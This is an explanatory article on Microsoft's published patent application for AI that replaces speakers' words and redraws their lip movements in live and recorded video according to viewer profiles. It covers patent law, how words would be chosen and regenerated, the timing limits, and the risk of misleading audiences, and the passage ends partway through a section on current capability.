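# Microsoft's patent application for AI that changes speakers' words and lip movements in live video

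## What Microsoft filed and how to read a patent application

In US patent application 2026/0341309 A1, Microsoft requests exclusive rights to software that changes what people say in live video. The software would detect certain words as a person speaks, replace them with other words in the audio, and redraw the speaker's mouth to match. The changes could depend on stored facts about the viewer, so two people watching the same speech could hear different words. Microsoft has no patent on this software and may never get one. An examiner at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejected the claims at first review.

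The applicant is Microsoft Technology Licensing, LLC, the subsidiary that holds Microsoft's patents, and the inventors are David Callaghan and Dinesh Kumar. The legal-information site Justia hosts the text (2026) under a long title that begins *Near Real-Time Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enhancement of Video* and also mentions augmented reality. Augmented reality adds computer images to a person's view of the real world, through glasses or on a phone screen. The application has 20 claims and 11 drawings, according to *Microsoft Files Patent to Rewrite What Speakers Say in Live Video* (2026) from Patentlyze, a website that tracks the patent filings of large technology companies.

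The first four digits of the publication number give the year of publication, and the code A1 marks a published application. A granted US patent has its own number and a code that starts with B.

### The system in outline

Microsoft divides the work between two pieces of software. An AI agent would analyse the live audio and choose the words to change. People use "AI agent" for almost any AI program that makes decisions and acts on them without asking a person at each step, but this agent has a narrow job. A generative AI system, meaning AI that produces new text, sound or images, would then make the replacement words and the altered picture. It would also rework the audio and video just before and after each replacement so that viewers do not notice the join. Microsoft calls these reworked moments transitions.

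The picture has to change to preserve lip sync, the match between a speaker's mouth movements and the sound the audience hears. Viewers quickly notice a mismatch, as in a badly dubbed film. Commercial software can already correct this. *LipSync*, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, takes an image of a face and a recording of speech and reshapes the lips to fit, without changing the head position or background.

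A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Microsoft uses the word "enhancement" in the title, but a clip in which the system has replaced one of the speaker's words and changed their lip movements to match is still a deepfake by this definition. This is true even if the new word is harmless, because the definition does not depend on motive. Cutting an "um" is a weaker case, because it removes something the speaker said without adding anything they did not say.

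All this would happen in "near-real-time", which in the filing means a delay of roughly 1 to 10 seconds, according to Patentlyze. Broadcasters already often delay live programmes by several seconds so that an operator can mute or bleep swear words before they reach the audience.

Microsoft proposes to use the gap differently, though. When the operator bleeps out a word, the audience can usually tell because they hear a tone or a silence, and everyone watching that channel gets the same cut. Microsoft's system would replace the word with another and hide the change, and it could do so differently for each viewer.

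### The problem Microsoft sets out to solve

Microsoft begins the application's background section by stating that people who present, lecture or perform, to a live audience or on screen, tend to use filler words, personal turns of phrase and colloquial terms. It describes existing recording methods as following an "exact copy" model, which captures sound and picture as faithfully as possible, including the filler. Removing the filler afterwards requires specialised tools and skilled technicians.

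That account is fair for live video but rather dated for recordings. *Edit Video By Editing Text* (Myers, 2019), a Stanford University news story from June 2019, described an algorithm for editing "talking head" footage, which shows a speaker from the shoulders up. An editor could add, delete or rearrange the speaker's words by changing a transcript, much as in a word processor. Researchers had therefore shown how to avoid much of the skilled labour almost six years before Microsoft filed.

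The application also covers recordings. In the summary on Justia, Microsoft describes a post-production version that would edit a finished recording for an intended audience, using the script or transcript if there is one. The live version, which gives the application its title, would edit for an individual user. Microsoft's complaint about existing tools is strongest for live speech, because there is no time for a technician to edit it and no finished transcript to work from.

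The stated problem also covers only some of the uses that Microsoft lists. Dupré (2026), in *Microsoft Patents an AI That Can Literally Put Words in People's Mouths*, reviewed the list for the technology site Futurism. Some entries fit the background section, such as "um" and "ah", coined terms, "y'all", and "bite the bullet". Others have little to do with verbal clutter, such as translating speech into the viewer's language, removing stutters and speech impediments, and replacing "offensive words, insensitive words, or inappropriate words".

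The background section ends by cautioning that the examples are not limited to the problems it identifies, which leaves Microsoft room for other uses. Lawyers put similar cautions in a great many applications, so it would be a mistake to read a hidden purpose into this one. But a reader who stopped at the background section would think the invention was for tidying up lectures and would miss the uses most likely to be controversial.

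### Why the application appeared in October 2026

Microsoft filed the application on April 29, 2025, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published it exactly 18 months later, on October 29, 2026. The timing follows from section 122(b) of the US patent statute, under which the office publishes applications promptly once 18 months have passed from the earliest filing date the applicant relies on, according to a USPTO notice about its publication system.

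Applicants have limited control over when their applications are published. They can ask for earlier publication, but they cannot choose the date, and the USPTO treats any such request as one for publication as soon as possible. They can also ask for no publication, provided that they do not seek protection for the same invention abroad under rules that require publication at 18 months. Microsoft's application was published on the default date, so its appearance in October 2026 is not evidence of a new decision by the company, such as a launch, a change of plan or renewed interest in the idea.

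Some press coverage got the filing date wrong. Dupré wrote on November 1, 2026 that Microsoft had "just filed" the patent, and TechSpot's *Microsoft patent filing describes AI that rewrites what people say in livestreams* dated the filing to late October. Microsoft had actually filed a year and a half earlier. The difference matters because AI changes quickly, and the application reflects what two inventors thought worth protecting in the spring of 2025.

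The US patent office used to keep applications confidential until it granted a patent. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 changed that, and the USPTO's *Changes to Implement Eighteen-Month Publication of Patent Applications* (2000) put the change into effect on November 29, 2000. Publication is meant to warn the public about pending applications, help people search for earlier inventions and spread technical knowledge. As a side effect, anyone can now read a company's ideas long before an examiner has finished reviewing them, including ideas that never become patents.

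### What an application gives Microsoft

A patent application is a request to the government for exclusive rights in an invention. The applicant has almost nothing to enforce until the patent office grants the request. According to the USPTO's guidance to patent owners, protection does not start until grant, and the words "patent pending" on a product have no legal effect beyond telling the public that an application exists.

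A published application can give the applicant what the USPTO calls provisional rights. The applicant may be able to collect a reasonable royalty from someone who uses the invention after publication but before the patent is granted. The other party must infringe a claim as published, the applicant must have notified that party, and the office must eventually grant a patent with a substantially identical claim. Microsoft may find the last condition hard to meet, because applicants usually rewrite their claims after a rejection. The more Microsoft changes the wording, the weaker any demand for back royalties becomes.

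If the USPTO grants the patent, Microsoft could stop others from making, using or selling the invention in the United States. Patents generally last 20 years from the filing date, so this one would run until about April 2045 if the company keeps paying the fees. The patent would not give Microsoft the right to use the system itself. According to the USPTO, that would still depend on other people's patents and the rest of the law. For example, a patent on rewriting a politician's speech in mid-sentence would not make it lawful to do so. Microsoft also would not have to build the system, and companies do seek patents on things they never sell, whether to license them or to keep rivals away.

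The application is also weak evidence that the system exists. The USPTO requires a written explanation full and clear enough for someone skilled in the field to make and use the invention, but it does not ordinarily require a working model. The inventors may have had a prototype in April 2025, but they did not need one to file.

### The description and the claims

Most confusion about patent stories comes from mixing up the description and the claims. The description covers the invention's background, how it would work, and what people might use it for. The claims are numbered sentences at the end that set the limits of the protection the applicant wants. In *Claims Must Particularly Point Out and Distinctly Claim the Invention*, a section of its manual for examiners, the USPTO treats clear claims as public notice of a patent's boundaries. When a patent owner sues, the court compares the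 accused product with the claims.

An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim refers to another claim, includes all of its conditions and adds at least one more. Patentlyze found a dependent claim in Microsoft's application under which the system keeps the original recording as "ground truth", an unaltered version to compare with the edited one. A system that deleted the original could still fall under a broader claim without that condition. The total of 20 claims is little evidence of Microsoft's ambitions, since the USPTO charges extra fees above 20 and many applicants stop there.

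A use that appears only in the description is therefore neither a protected right nor a promise. Applicants have good reason to list many uses, because the patent office requires the description to clearly support the wording of every claim, and anything left out at the start is hard to claim later. Microsoft's inclusion of "y'all" among the terms its system could remove shows that the company wanted the description to be broad enough to cover colloquial speech, not that anyone there plans to remove the word from live television.

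A patent application's description and claims can differ by as little as a conjunction. In the summary on Justia, which is part of the description, the system picks words according to a set of parameters (in effect, rules) "and/or" a profile of the user, and it uses an AI agent only "in some cases". The passage of claim 1 that Patentlyze reproduces requires all three.

If a broadcaster's software replaced the same list of swear words for its whole audience, without any profiles, it would fit Microsoft's summary quite well. But it would fall outside claim 1 as filed, because a product infringes a claim only if it meets every condition in it. Microsoft states, in the usual legal wording, that the summary is not intended as an aid in determining the scope of the claims.

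## How the system would choose which words to change

The system would first have to work out what the speaker was saying. In the passage of claim 1 that Patentlyze quotes, the AI agent chooses what to change from words "as scanned from the live audio recording". This almost certainly means speech recognition, software that turns sound into text and records when each word starts and ends. The agent would compare the text with a set of rules and with the viewer profile, and mark the words to change.

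Simple versions of this do not need modern AI. In October 2008, Microsoft received a patent on automatic censorship of broadcast audio. *Microsoft Gets Patent on Broadcast Censorship Solution* (Torrens, 2008) described the aim as removing the human censor from the process. According to The Register (2008), the system checked speech against a library of undesirable words, and when it found a likely match, it made the word inaudible or replaced it with an acceptable one.

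A library like that works fairly well for swear words, but it would miss much of what Microsoft now wants to catch. "Like" is filler in "it was, like, huge" and a verb in "I like it", and a list of words can't separate the two uses. Nor can a list include a word the speaker has just made up. An AI agent could use the rest of the sentence to handle both problems, which may be why claim 1 requires an agent.

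The agent would have to wait for context, though. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a speaker says two or three words in one second and about 25 in ten. With a one-second delay, the agent would have to decide what to do about "bite" at roughly the moment it heard "bullet". It also could not use the whole delay for listening, because it would have to make the new audio and video in that time.

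### Who sets the rules and who fills in the profile

Microsoft distinguishes the parameters from the profile. The parameters are rules, such as "remove swear words for viewers under 16". The profile holds the facts needed to apply them, such as the viewer's age.

According to the summary on Justia, the system would use the profile to choose the replacement words as well as to help pick out which words to change. A rule could mark the same idiom for every viewer, but one viewer could then hear a plain-English version and another an idiom from their own country.

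It is much less clear who would control the profile and parameters. Patentlyze describes the profile as one "you set up" and sums up the parameters as "custom viewer rules". That may be right, but neither Microsoft's summary nor the quoted part of claim 1 confirms it. The phrase "a profile of a user" identifies whom the profile describes, but not who fills it in. Viewers could enter their own details, parents could enter them for their children, or a streaming service could copy them from the customer's account.

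The rules could vary even more, depending on who sets them. A viewer might select them from a menu, a broadcaster might set them to satisfy its regulator, or an employer might set them for staff meetings. The software's maker would presumably supply defaults, which many people never change.

For finished recordings, the profile describes an intended audience, and the publisher would be the obvious person to write it. For example, a publisher could prepare one version of a lecture for 12-year-olds, and every child who watched it would hear the same words without having chosen the edits.

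Patentlyze gives age, languages and place of residence as examples of what the profile contains, while TechSpot lists age, location and native language. Some second-hand reports add religion, ethnicity, education, and samples of the user's voice or video, but these are best treated as unconfirmed because neither Patentlyze nor TechSpot mentions them in describing the profile.

Patentlyze describes a second independent claim, for translation, in which the system replaces words in any language missing from the viewer's profile. It therefore matters whether the profile lists every language the viewer speaks or only their native one. For example, a native Portuguese speaker who also speaks English would hear an English speech in Portuguese, whether they wanted to or not, unless the profile listed both languages.

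Patentlyze says the AI would flag words "you would rather not hear", but a viewer's age and address don't show which words those are. Some 20-year-olds hate swearing, for example. Unless the profile also records preferences, somebody has to write rules for guessing a viewer's dislikes from those facts. Whoever writes the rules would have more influence over the edits than the person who fills in the profile.

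### The kinds of words on Microsoft's list

Dupré and Patentlyze both report what Microsoft says the system could change. The table below sorts those targets by how much a change could mislead the audience about what the speaker meant. The examples "um", "ah", "y'all" and "bite the bullet" come from coverage of the application, and the others are illustrative. The last row is based on Microsoft's mention of fact-checking.

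| What the agent would mark | Example | Likely effect of a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background noise | A slamming door | Usually none |
| Fillers and stutters | "Um", "ah" | The speaker sounds more fluent and more certain |
| Mumbled or mispronounced words | "Fifty" that sounds like "fifteen" | None if the agent guesses correctly, a false statement if it does not |
| Colloquial terms | "Y'all", "bite the bullet" | The gist survives, but the speaker's tone and regional voice may not |
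| Coined terms | A scientist's name for a new effect | The new idea can vanish with its name |
| Misused or misspoken words | "Austria" for "Australia" | The audience gets the intended word and never learns of the slip |
| Offensive, insensitive or inappropriate words | A swear word, a slur | Anything from a milder tone to a false impression of the speaker |
| Factual statements | A wrong budget figure | The speaker appears to have asserted something else |

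The order is rough, and a particular case may belong several rows higher or lower. Fillers are near the top because they rarely carry information. But if a reporter asks a minister whether they knew about a payment and the minister answers "um, ah, no", viewers would reasonably consider the hesitation when deciding whether to believe the answer. An agent that removed the fillers would make the denial sound more confident than it was.

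Mumbled and misspoken words both require the agent to guess what the speaker meant, but the second guess is much harder. The sound of a mumbled word narrows the options, whereas a misspoken word is clearly pronounced and only knowledge of the subject reveals the mistake. If a head of government promises to defend Austria but meant Australia, the slip is itself news, and for some hours nobody outside the room may know whether it was a slip.

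Words are also "mispronounced" or "misused" only relative to some standard. Software trained mostly on American speech might flag a Glaswegian's vowels as mispronounced, even though they are correct in Glasgow. People have argued for generations over whether "disinterested" can mean "bored", so a rule for misused words would have to either allow that meaning or treat it as an error.

Coined terms belong further down the table than slang, although the two appear side by side. Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads by copying. If software had changed it to "idea" in a lecture that year, the audience would have followed every sentence and missed the point of the talk. A private nickname for a colleague is also a coined term, but replacing it would help listeners, so the agent would have to tell the two kinds apart.

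The group that starts with offensive words is the widest. People can write a reasonable list of swear words, but not of "inappropriate" words, because what is inappropriate depends on the occasion. A frank anatomical term suits a medical lecture but might not suit a school assembly. It also matters whether the speaker is using a word or quoting it. If a journalist reads out a slur from a politician's leaked message and the system replaces it with a milder word, viewers will think the politician wrote something milder.

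Translation is the easiest case for selection, since the agent only has to recognise the language and compare it with the viewer's profile. It is also the most sweeping, because the system could change every word of a speech. Read literally, the test would also cover isolated foreign phrases. If an English speaker said "c'est la vie" to a viewer without French in their profile, the speaker would appear to say "that's life", which keeps the meaning but loses the small joke of saying it in French.

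### Deleting a word or replacing it

Dupré describes a system that can alter or remove words. Microsoft mentions only replacement in its summary, but deleting fillers such as "um" makes more sense, because no other word would work better in their place.

Grammar would often decide whether the system deletes a word or replaces it. The system can cut "damn" from "the damn printer is broken" and leave a complete sentence, but "this printer is crap" needs a replacement for its last word. If the system supplies "unreliable", the speaker seems to have made a measured complaint. The 2008 patent also described silencing or replacing words, but only in the audio, so a viewer who could see the speaker's lips had some chance of noticing.

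Deletion is usually the more cautious edit, but it changes the meaning of a sentence when the deleted words qualified it. Patentlyze gives "you know" as an example of the clutter that the software could clean up. Phrases such as "sort of" and "I think" are often just as empty, but an engineer who said "the repair sort of worked" could reasonably object to having it changed to "the repair worked."

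### Where the replacement words would come from

The system could use fixed substitutions for common cases, such as replacing "y'all" with "you all". For idioms and clumsy phrasing, a generative AI system could write a new version that fits the sentence. Microsoft also proposes finding replacement words through an internet search, which Dupré, Patentlyze and TechSpot all mention.

The obvious use for a search is to look up a term that the software does not recognise. For example, a search could find the official name of a motorway from its local nickname. This would work best for terms that many people have written about. A search for a newly coined word would return nothing, or pages about something else with the same spelling, so the agent would need to detect the bad result and leave the word unchanged.

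Patentlyze reports that Microsoft also "floats instant fact-checking". This would differ from the other kinds of selection because a word such as "forty" is neither true nor false on its own. Within the delay, the agent would have to pick out a checkable statement, such as "the bridge will cost forty million dollars", search for evidence, decide which sources to trust, judge whether the statement conflicted with them, and find the word that made it wrong.

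Viewer profiles contribute little to judging whether a speaker has made a mistake, because a fact such as the cost of a bridge does not depend on the viewer's age. A profile could still affect how the system presents a correct number, for instance by converting a temperature to Celsius for a viewer in France, but that would not be correcting a mistake.

Live events are especially difficult because the speaker is often the first to make the information public. When the head of a central bank announces a new interest rate, almost every page on the internet still shows the old one. An agent that relied on its search results would wrongly replace the new rate with the old one. Careful designers would exempt new announcements, but the agent would then have to distinguish news from error within a few seconds, which sometimes takes journalists more than an afternoon.

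After finding a wrong figure, the system could leave the speech alone and show a note on the screen, as television fact-checkers do, or it could replace the figure like any other marked word. A silent replacement would give viewers the better figure but hide the speaker's mistake, which may be the more useful thing to know in an election debate. A note would show them both. TechSpot observes that Microsoft does not say whether the system would tell users which edits it had made or why.

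### One sentence for two viewers

An invented example shows how the rules and the profile could combine to give viewers different versions of one speech, the prospect that IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's AI Patent Could Put Words in Your Mouth Mid-Sentence* (2026) highlights. Suppose a mayor in Ohio says on a live stream:

"Um, we'll have to bite the bullet, because the damn bridge will cost forty million dollars."

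The mayor has misremembered the cost, which the city's published budget gives as sixty million. The streaming service has set three rules. It deletes fillers for everyone, deletes swear words for viewers under 16, and puts English idioms into plain words for viewers who aren't native English speakers. Account holders can also switch on fact-checking with silent replacement.

The first viewer is 45, lives in Ohio, speaks only English and has left fact-checking off. The agent marks one word, and this viewer hears, "We'll have to bite the bullet, because the damn bridge will cost forty million dollars."

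The second viewer is 12 and lives in Lisbon. The profile lists Portuguese as the native language and English as a second language, so the system does not translate the speech. A parent has switched on fact-checking. This viewer hears, "We'll have to accept something unpleasant, because the bridge will cost sixty million dollars."

Each edit follows a defensible rule, and the second viewer is better informed about the bridge but worse informed about the mayor, who now seems to be more polite and to have a firmer grip on the budget. Apart from whether such tailoring is acceptable, the example shows a practical problem with how the system selects words.

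Suppose a council member replies, "It's not forty million, it's sixty, and please don't swear." The first viewer would understand this, but the second, who heard the mayor politely say sixty, would hear a colleague object to things the mayor apparently never said. To keep the conversation coherent, the agent would have to keep a record of what it had changed for the second viewer and mark the reply for changes too, even though the reply is accurate and contains no filler, idiom or swear word.

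## How the system would replace the words and redraw the lips

After the agent marks a word, the generative AI system has to change it in both the audio and the video before the viewer reaches that point in the speech. In the invented example, the mayor says "bite the bullet", but the 12-year-old in Lisbon hears "accept something unpleasant". The replacement is longer than the original, which makes it a good test of how the steps work together.

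According to Patentlyze's caption for the application's first drawing, cameras and microphones capture people as they speak so that AI can change the words and video frames before display. The sound and picture need a common clock because the system would use the timing of a word in the audio to find the frames that show the speaker saying it. At 30 frames per second, a common rate for online video, a 0.8-second phrase covers 24 frames.

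### What "near-real-time" means

Microsoft's system would have to understand a phrase, write another one, speak it and redraw part of the speaker's face within a delay of roughly 1 to 10 seconds, which Microsoft calls near-real-time. An operator who bleeps swear words in a live broadcast only has to recognise a word and press a button.

A longer delay gives the system more time for each edit, but it doesn't help if the system can't keep up on average. If the software needed two seconds to redraw one second of video, it could replace a single word and catch up while the speaker carried on. But if it had to redraw the mouth continuously, it would fall another second behind for each second of speech it redrew, and would use up a ten-second delay after ten seconds of speech. The designers would then need faster software or several chips sharing the work.

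The acceptable delay also depends on the event. Five seconds matters little to someone watching a lecture, but even one second is awkward in a video meeting, because people start to answer before they hear that someone else is already talking.

Many live streams already have delays much longer than Microsoft's range of 1 to 10 seconds. O'Reilly's *The State of Video* puts the delay on a platform like YouTube Live at 15 to 60 seconds, and it can differ between viewers. Few people would notice another five seconds on such a stream. Microsoft's range would then have to cover only the editing, since the total delay from speaker to viewer is longer.

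### Making the new audio

The system needs the replacement words as speech as well as text. Microsoft does not say in its summary that they must be in the speaker's own voice, but otherwise there would be little point in smoothing the transitions between the original and replacement speech. The usual method is voice cloning, in which AI learns from recordings of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. The system could collect samples as the person talked during a live event, but it would have very few in the first minute. Earlier recordings would help with a well-known speaker.

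The new phrase also has to sound like the rest of the sentence. If the mayor is shouting over traffic, a calm "accept something unpleasant" will stand out even if the voice is a perfect copy. In a large hall, the echo of "bullet" outlasts the word itself, so the system would have to remove both and give the new phrase its own echo. Any applause or coughing should continue underneath. One way to do this is to separate the voice from the other sounds, replace only the voice, and mix them together again.

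Sometimes the neighbouring words have to change as well. English speakers usually say "to" with a short, dull vowel before a consonant, as in "to bite", and with a fuller one before a vowel sound, as in "to accept". If the system cuts "damn" from "a damn estimate", it has to change "a" to "an".

### Redrawing the mouth

To say "bite the bullet", the mayor closes their lips twice, once for each "b". "Accept something unpleasant" needs three closures at different moments, for the "p" in "accept", the "m" in "something" and the "p" in "unpleasant". The system would have to remove the old closures, draw the new ones at the right times, and move the jaw and cheeks to match.

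Software can change a speaker's lip movements by generating a new video from a still image, or by keeping the original video and redrawing only part of the face. According to *EditYourself* (2026), a paper on altering existing footage of people talking, the person's likeness tends to drift over the course of a video generated from a still image, and the software makes up details the image doesn't show, such as teeth and wrinkles.

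Microsoft does not commit to a method in the summary, but partial redrawing looks like the better fit because a live broadcast supplies a steady stream of real footage. Descript, which makes audio and video editing software, has a model that redraws the lower face from new audio while preserving the person's identity, the lighting and the boundary with the untouched picture. *Video Regenerate* (He, Bendel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes the speaker's appearance from a few frames elsewhere in the same video. It needs no extra training for each speaker, which would matter at a live event where a new panellist can start talking at any time.

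But if the mayor has barely opened their mouth so far, the reference frames give the system little evidence of what the mayor's teeth look like.

The system also has to leave the rest of the picture undisturbed. According to *LiveEdit* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the two main obstacles to practical editing of streaming video are keeping the background and other unedited areas stable and working fast enough. In the mayor's case, a shirt collar that flickers for half a second could reveal the edit even if the lips are right.

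Mark (2026), in *Microsoft files patent for AI that can rewrite what people say*, reports that the application also describes changing the camera angle to direct attention away from the speaker. This may be easier than redrawing the lips for some shots. Film editors often cut to a listener's face to hide a join in the sound. If the event had a second camera, the system could show the audience while the mayor "said" the new phrase, without redrawing any lips. It couldn't do this for every edit, because viewers would see too little of the mayor.

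### Smoothing the joins

Microsoft includes the transitions because words run into each other. When the mayor says "to bite", their lips start closing for the "b" before "to" ends, whereas they would stay open in "to accept". The system therefore has to redraw the last frames of "to", even though the mayor said that word and the viewer still hears it.

If the system deletes a word, such as a half-second "um", from both the sound and the picture, the mayor's head may jump to a new position. Editors call this a jump cut. Descript handles jump cuts in recordings by generating a short stretch of video to connect the two sides. Its model uses the audio and the real frames just before and after the gap, and creates as many new frames as it needs.

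A live system that worked this way could not finish the join until the camera had recorded what came after it, so even an infinitely fast computer would need some delay. The system could instead keep the half second and show the mayor with a closed mouth. This would avoid the jump but replace the "um" with silence, so a speaker who constantly says "um" would seem to pause just as often.

### Finding an extra half second

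These invented timings show how the steps could share a five-second delay. Suppose the mayor takes 0.8 seconds to say "bite the bullet" and then pauses for 0.6 seconds before "because".

| Seconds after the mayor starts "bite" | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | The mayor finishes "bullet" |
| 1.4 | The mayor starts "because" |
| 1.7 | The agent marks the idiom |
| 2.0 | The generative AI system has chosen "accept something unpleasant" |
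| 2.6 | The new audio is ready |
| 4.2 | The redrawn frames and both transitions are ready |
| 5.0 | The viewer hears the start of "accept" |

The system finishes with 0.8 seconds to spare, but the new phrase is too long. At the mayor's normal pace it takes 1.3 seconds, or 39 frames instead of 24, so the system has to make up the half-second difference.

The system could speed up the speech. Fitting the new phrase into 0.8 seconds would make it about 63% faster than the mayor's normal pace, which would sound ridiculous. The system could instead speed up a longer stretch, for instance by fitting 5.5 seconds of speech into 5 seconds. Many viewers might not notice speech that is only 10% faster, but the system would also change the timing of words that nobody had marked.

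Trimming the pause works better here. Cutting it from 0.6 seconds to 0.1 gives the system exactly the half second it needs. Because the camera kept filming during the pause, the system can draw the extra mouth movements on 15 real frames and does not need to invent any background. But the mayor may have paused deliberately before announcing a large bill, and the edit would remove most of that pause.

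If there is no pause, the system could lengthen the delay and play everything after the phrase half a second later. The mayor would keep a natural pace, but the system would need 15 additional frames that the camera never recorded. It would have to generate them in full, including the mayor's hands and anyone walking past, or slow down the surrounding video. Ten such edits would also increase this viewer's delay from five seconds to ten, the top of Microsoft's range.

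Deletions would recover some of the time. If the mayor's "um" lasts 0.4 seconds and "damn" lasts 0.3, cutting both saves 0.7 seconds, which is more than the extra time needed for the idiom. A speaker who uses many fillers may therefore be easier to edit than a concise one. According to Mark, the application also covers removing long pauses, which would save more time.

The system could also choose a shorter replacement. "Accept the cost" has four syllables, like "bite the bullet", and should take about the same time to say, but it narrows the mayor's meaning to money. People who write dubbed dialogue for films routinely make this kind of compromise, but they have more time to choose their words than the system's 0.3 seconds.

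### Where the editing would happen

Finally, the system would deliver the edited speech to the right viewer. Patentlyze reports that it could run on a phone, tablet, video camera or augmented reality glasses, using the device's own chips. Mark adds that it could also run on cloud systems, which are data-centre computers that a company uses over the internet.

A streaming service that did the editing in the cloud would not necessarily need a separate version for each viewer. The mayor's stream has three settings that differ between viewers: removing swear words, simplifying idioms and correcting facts. Each can be on or off, so eight versions would cover any number of viewers. Offering the speech in 20 languages could raise the total to 160, and more detailed profiles would quickly increase it further.

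Editing on the viewer's phone avoids this problem. The service could send everyone the same original stream, and each phone would edit its own copy without sending the viewer's profile anywhere. Video players usually store a few seconds of a stream before showing them, so the phone could do some of the editing during that delay. But the phone would need a powerful enough chip, and the editing would drain its battery. Because the original would reach the phone, the app's maker could easily include a button to switch the edits off.

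The same list of devices includes a camera, but a camera that edits speech could not tailor it to each viewer, because its eventual audience is unknown. It would apply one profile, perhaps its owner's, and everyone would receive the same altered version.

Someone wearing augmented reality glasses in the same room as the mayor would hear the mayor say "bite the bullet" and see the mayor's lips move at least a second before the edited version arrived. To hide the original, the glasses would need to block the real sound and cover the mayor's face with a delayed picture. The idea makes more sense if the glasses show a speaker who is somewhere else.

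On any device, other parts of the picture can contradict the new words. Mark reports that the system could modify captions, which it would need to do because a caption reading "bite the bullet" would expose the edit. A sign-language interpreter in the corner of the screen would be much harder to handle. The interpreter would still be signing what the mayor really said, so the system would have to redraw the interpreter's hands to match the new words.

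### Translating a whole speech

In translation mode, the system would replace speech in any language not listed in the viewer's profile with a translation, and redraw the speaker's lips to match. TechSpot points out that YouTube already offers AI audio translation, so the system would mainly add live translation and matching lip movements.

Continuous speech requires much more redrawing than a word swap. Replacing the mayor's idiom takes 39 new frames plus the transitions, whereas one minute of continuous speech has 1,800 frames, and the system would have to redraw the mouth in nearly all of them.

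Word order also makes the timing harder. A German politician might say, "Ich habe den Vorschlag gestern im Ausschuss abgelehnt," which means "I rejected the proposal in committee yesterday." The word for "rejected" comes last in German but second in English. Until the politician says it, the sentence could still end with "unterstützt", or "supported".

If the sentence takes 3.5 seconds to say, a system with a one-second delay would have to start speaking English before the verb revealed which side the politician was on. It could guess the verb and risk reversing the politician's position, or rearrange the English to begin with "As for the proposal, in committee yesterday", which is clumsy but safe. Human interpreters use both techniques. A ten-second delay would be enough for this sentence, though not for the longest ones in a German parliamentary debate.

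Translations also differ in length from the original. "Bridge repairs start Monday" has six syllables, and a natural Spanish translation, "Las obras del puente empiezan el lunes", has twelve. Spanish speakers make up part of the difference because they tend to say more syllables per second. A word swap lasts a second or two before the original recording resumes, but a translation replaces the whole speech, so any time the system loses on one sentence carries over into the next unless it shortens something.

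Redrawing the lips would also leave the speaker's other movements timed to the original words. If a minister holds up three fingers while saying "three" in German, viewers may hear the English "three" two seconds after the hand has gone down.

In one respect, translation is easier than replacing a phrase. The mayor's real voice comes directly before and after the artificial "accept something unpleasant", so viewers can compare the two. In a fully translated speech, viewers hear only the artificial voice, so a slight difference from the speaker's own is much harder to notice.

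Patentlyze suggests that people could use the system to watch a concert in another language. The singer's remarks between songs would be no harder to translate than any other speech, but the songs would be harder because the translated words would have to fit the tune. Listeners may well prefer the original songs anyway.

### Editing finished recordings

Most of these timing problems don't arise in post-production, when the speech is already over. According to the summary on Justia, the system would first change the words in any script or transcript, then change the audio to match the text and add audio transitions around the new words. It would then alter the video to match the new audio. An AI agent could decide what to change in the transcript, a decision that a person made with the Stanford algorithm from 2019.

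Without a deadline, the system could listen to the entire lecture before changing anything, and it could redo any frames that looked wrong. A longer phrase would simply make the video longer. Someone could also watch the result before the audience saw it, which is probably the biggest practical advantage over the live version.

Mark reports that the system could also compare live speech with an existing script. If the mayor was reading from a prepared text, the system could write the replacement for "bite the bullet" and generate its audio before the mayor reached the phrase. During the speech, it would then mainly have to adjust the timing and redraw the lips. But politicians often depart from their scripts on purpose, so the system would have to avoid changing improvised remarks back to the prepared wording.

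According to Mark, the application also mentions updating information to reflect the latest understanding. This could be useful for teaching material but would be misleading in a historical recording. An astronomer lecturing in 2005 would have called Pluto a planet, because astronomers did not reclassify it until 2006. If the system changed "planet" to "dwarf planet", students would learn the current term but think the lecturer had used it in 2005.

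### Generating a summary in the speaker's voice

Mark also describes a mode for shortening recorded speeches. The system would identify a speech's main points, write a shorter script, and generate audio and video of the original speaker delivering it, using samples of their face and voice. These details are less certain than those of the live system, because Microsoft does not mention this mode in the summary on Justia and Mark's article is a second-hand account on a financial news blog.

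At 150 words a minute, an hour-long lecture contains about 9,000 words and a five-minute summary about 750. The system could reuse the real footage for any sentence it kept intact. For sentences it wrote itself, it would have no original performance to adjust, so it would have to generate the speaker's head movements, expressions and gestures as well as the lips. The problems that *EditYourself* describes, such as the speaker's likeness drifting, become more serious over these longer stretches. However, the system would have an hour of reference footage from the lecture instead of a single image.

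Summarizing also requires choosing what to leave out. If a doctor gives a general rule and then spends ten minutes on the exceptions, the short version might show the doctor giving only the rule. Readers of a written summary know that somebody else may have chosen what to include, but in this mode the doctor would seem to have made that choice.

### What Microsoft leaves open

Microsoft's abstract, background and summary do not name an AI model or give an error rate or test result, and neither does Mark's account of the other parts of the application. Readers therefore can't judge how often a redrawn mouth would look wrong or the new voice would falter.

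In the summary, Microsoft also does not explain how far a transition extends on either side of a replacement, or what the system would do if the speaker turned away, held a microphone in front of their mouth, or talked at the same time as someone else.

The application does not say what happens if the new frames are not ready when the viewer reaches the phrase, which is its most important omission. The system could play the original, mute the sound or freeze the picture. For "bite the bullet", playing the original would do no harm. If the phrase contains a swear word and the viewer is 12, the parent who set up the profile would probably prefer silence. If the phrase is in a language the viewer doesn't speak, silence and the original are about equally useless, and a longer delay might be the best choice.

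## Whether current AI could do this during a live broadcast

Current AI could probably replace a short phrase in a live speech within Microsoft's range of 1 to 10 seconds, if a single speaker faces the camera, speaks clearly and keeps their mouth in view. The system would also need a data-centre chip. Speech recognition and voice cloning are already fast enough. Redrawing lips convincingly at live speed is newer and is the step most likely to fail on ordinary broadcast footage.

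### How the research reached live speed

The 2019 Stanford algorithm by Ohad Fried and colleagues searched existing footage of the speaker for mouth movements that matched the edited transcript, then blended them into a new video. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Changing Video Editing* (2021) described software from Fried's co-author Maneesh Agrawala that could show a person saying almost anything an editor typed, given enough raw video. The need for that footage would rule out using the software on a stranger who stands up to ask a question at a live event.

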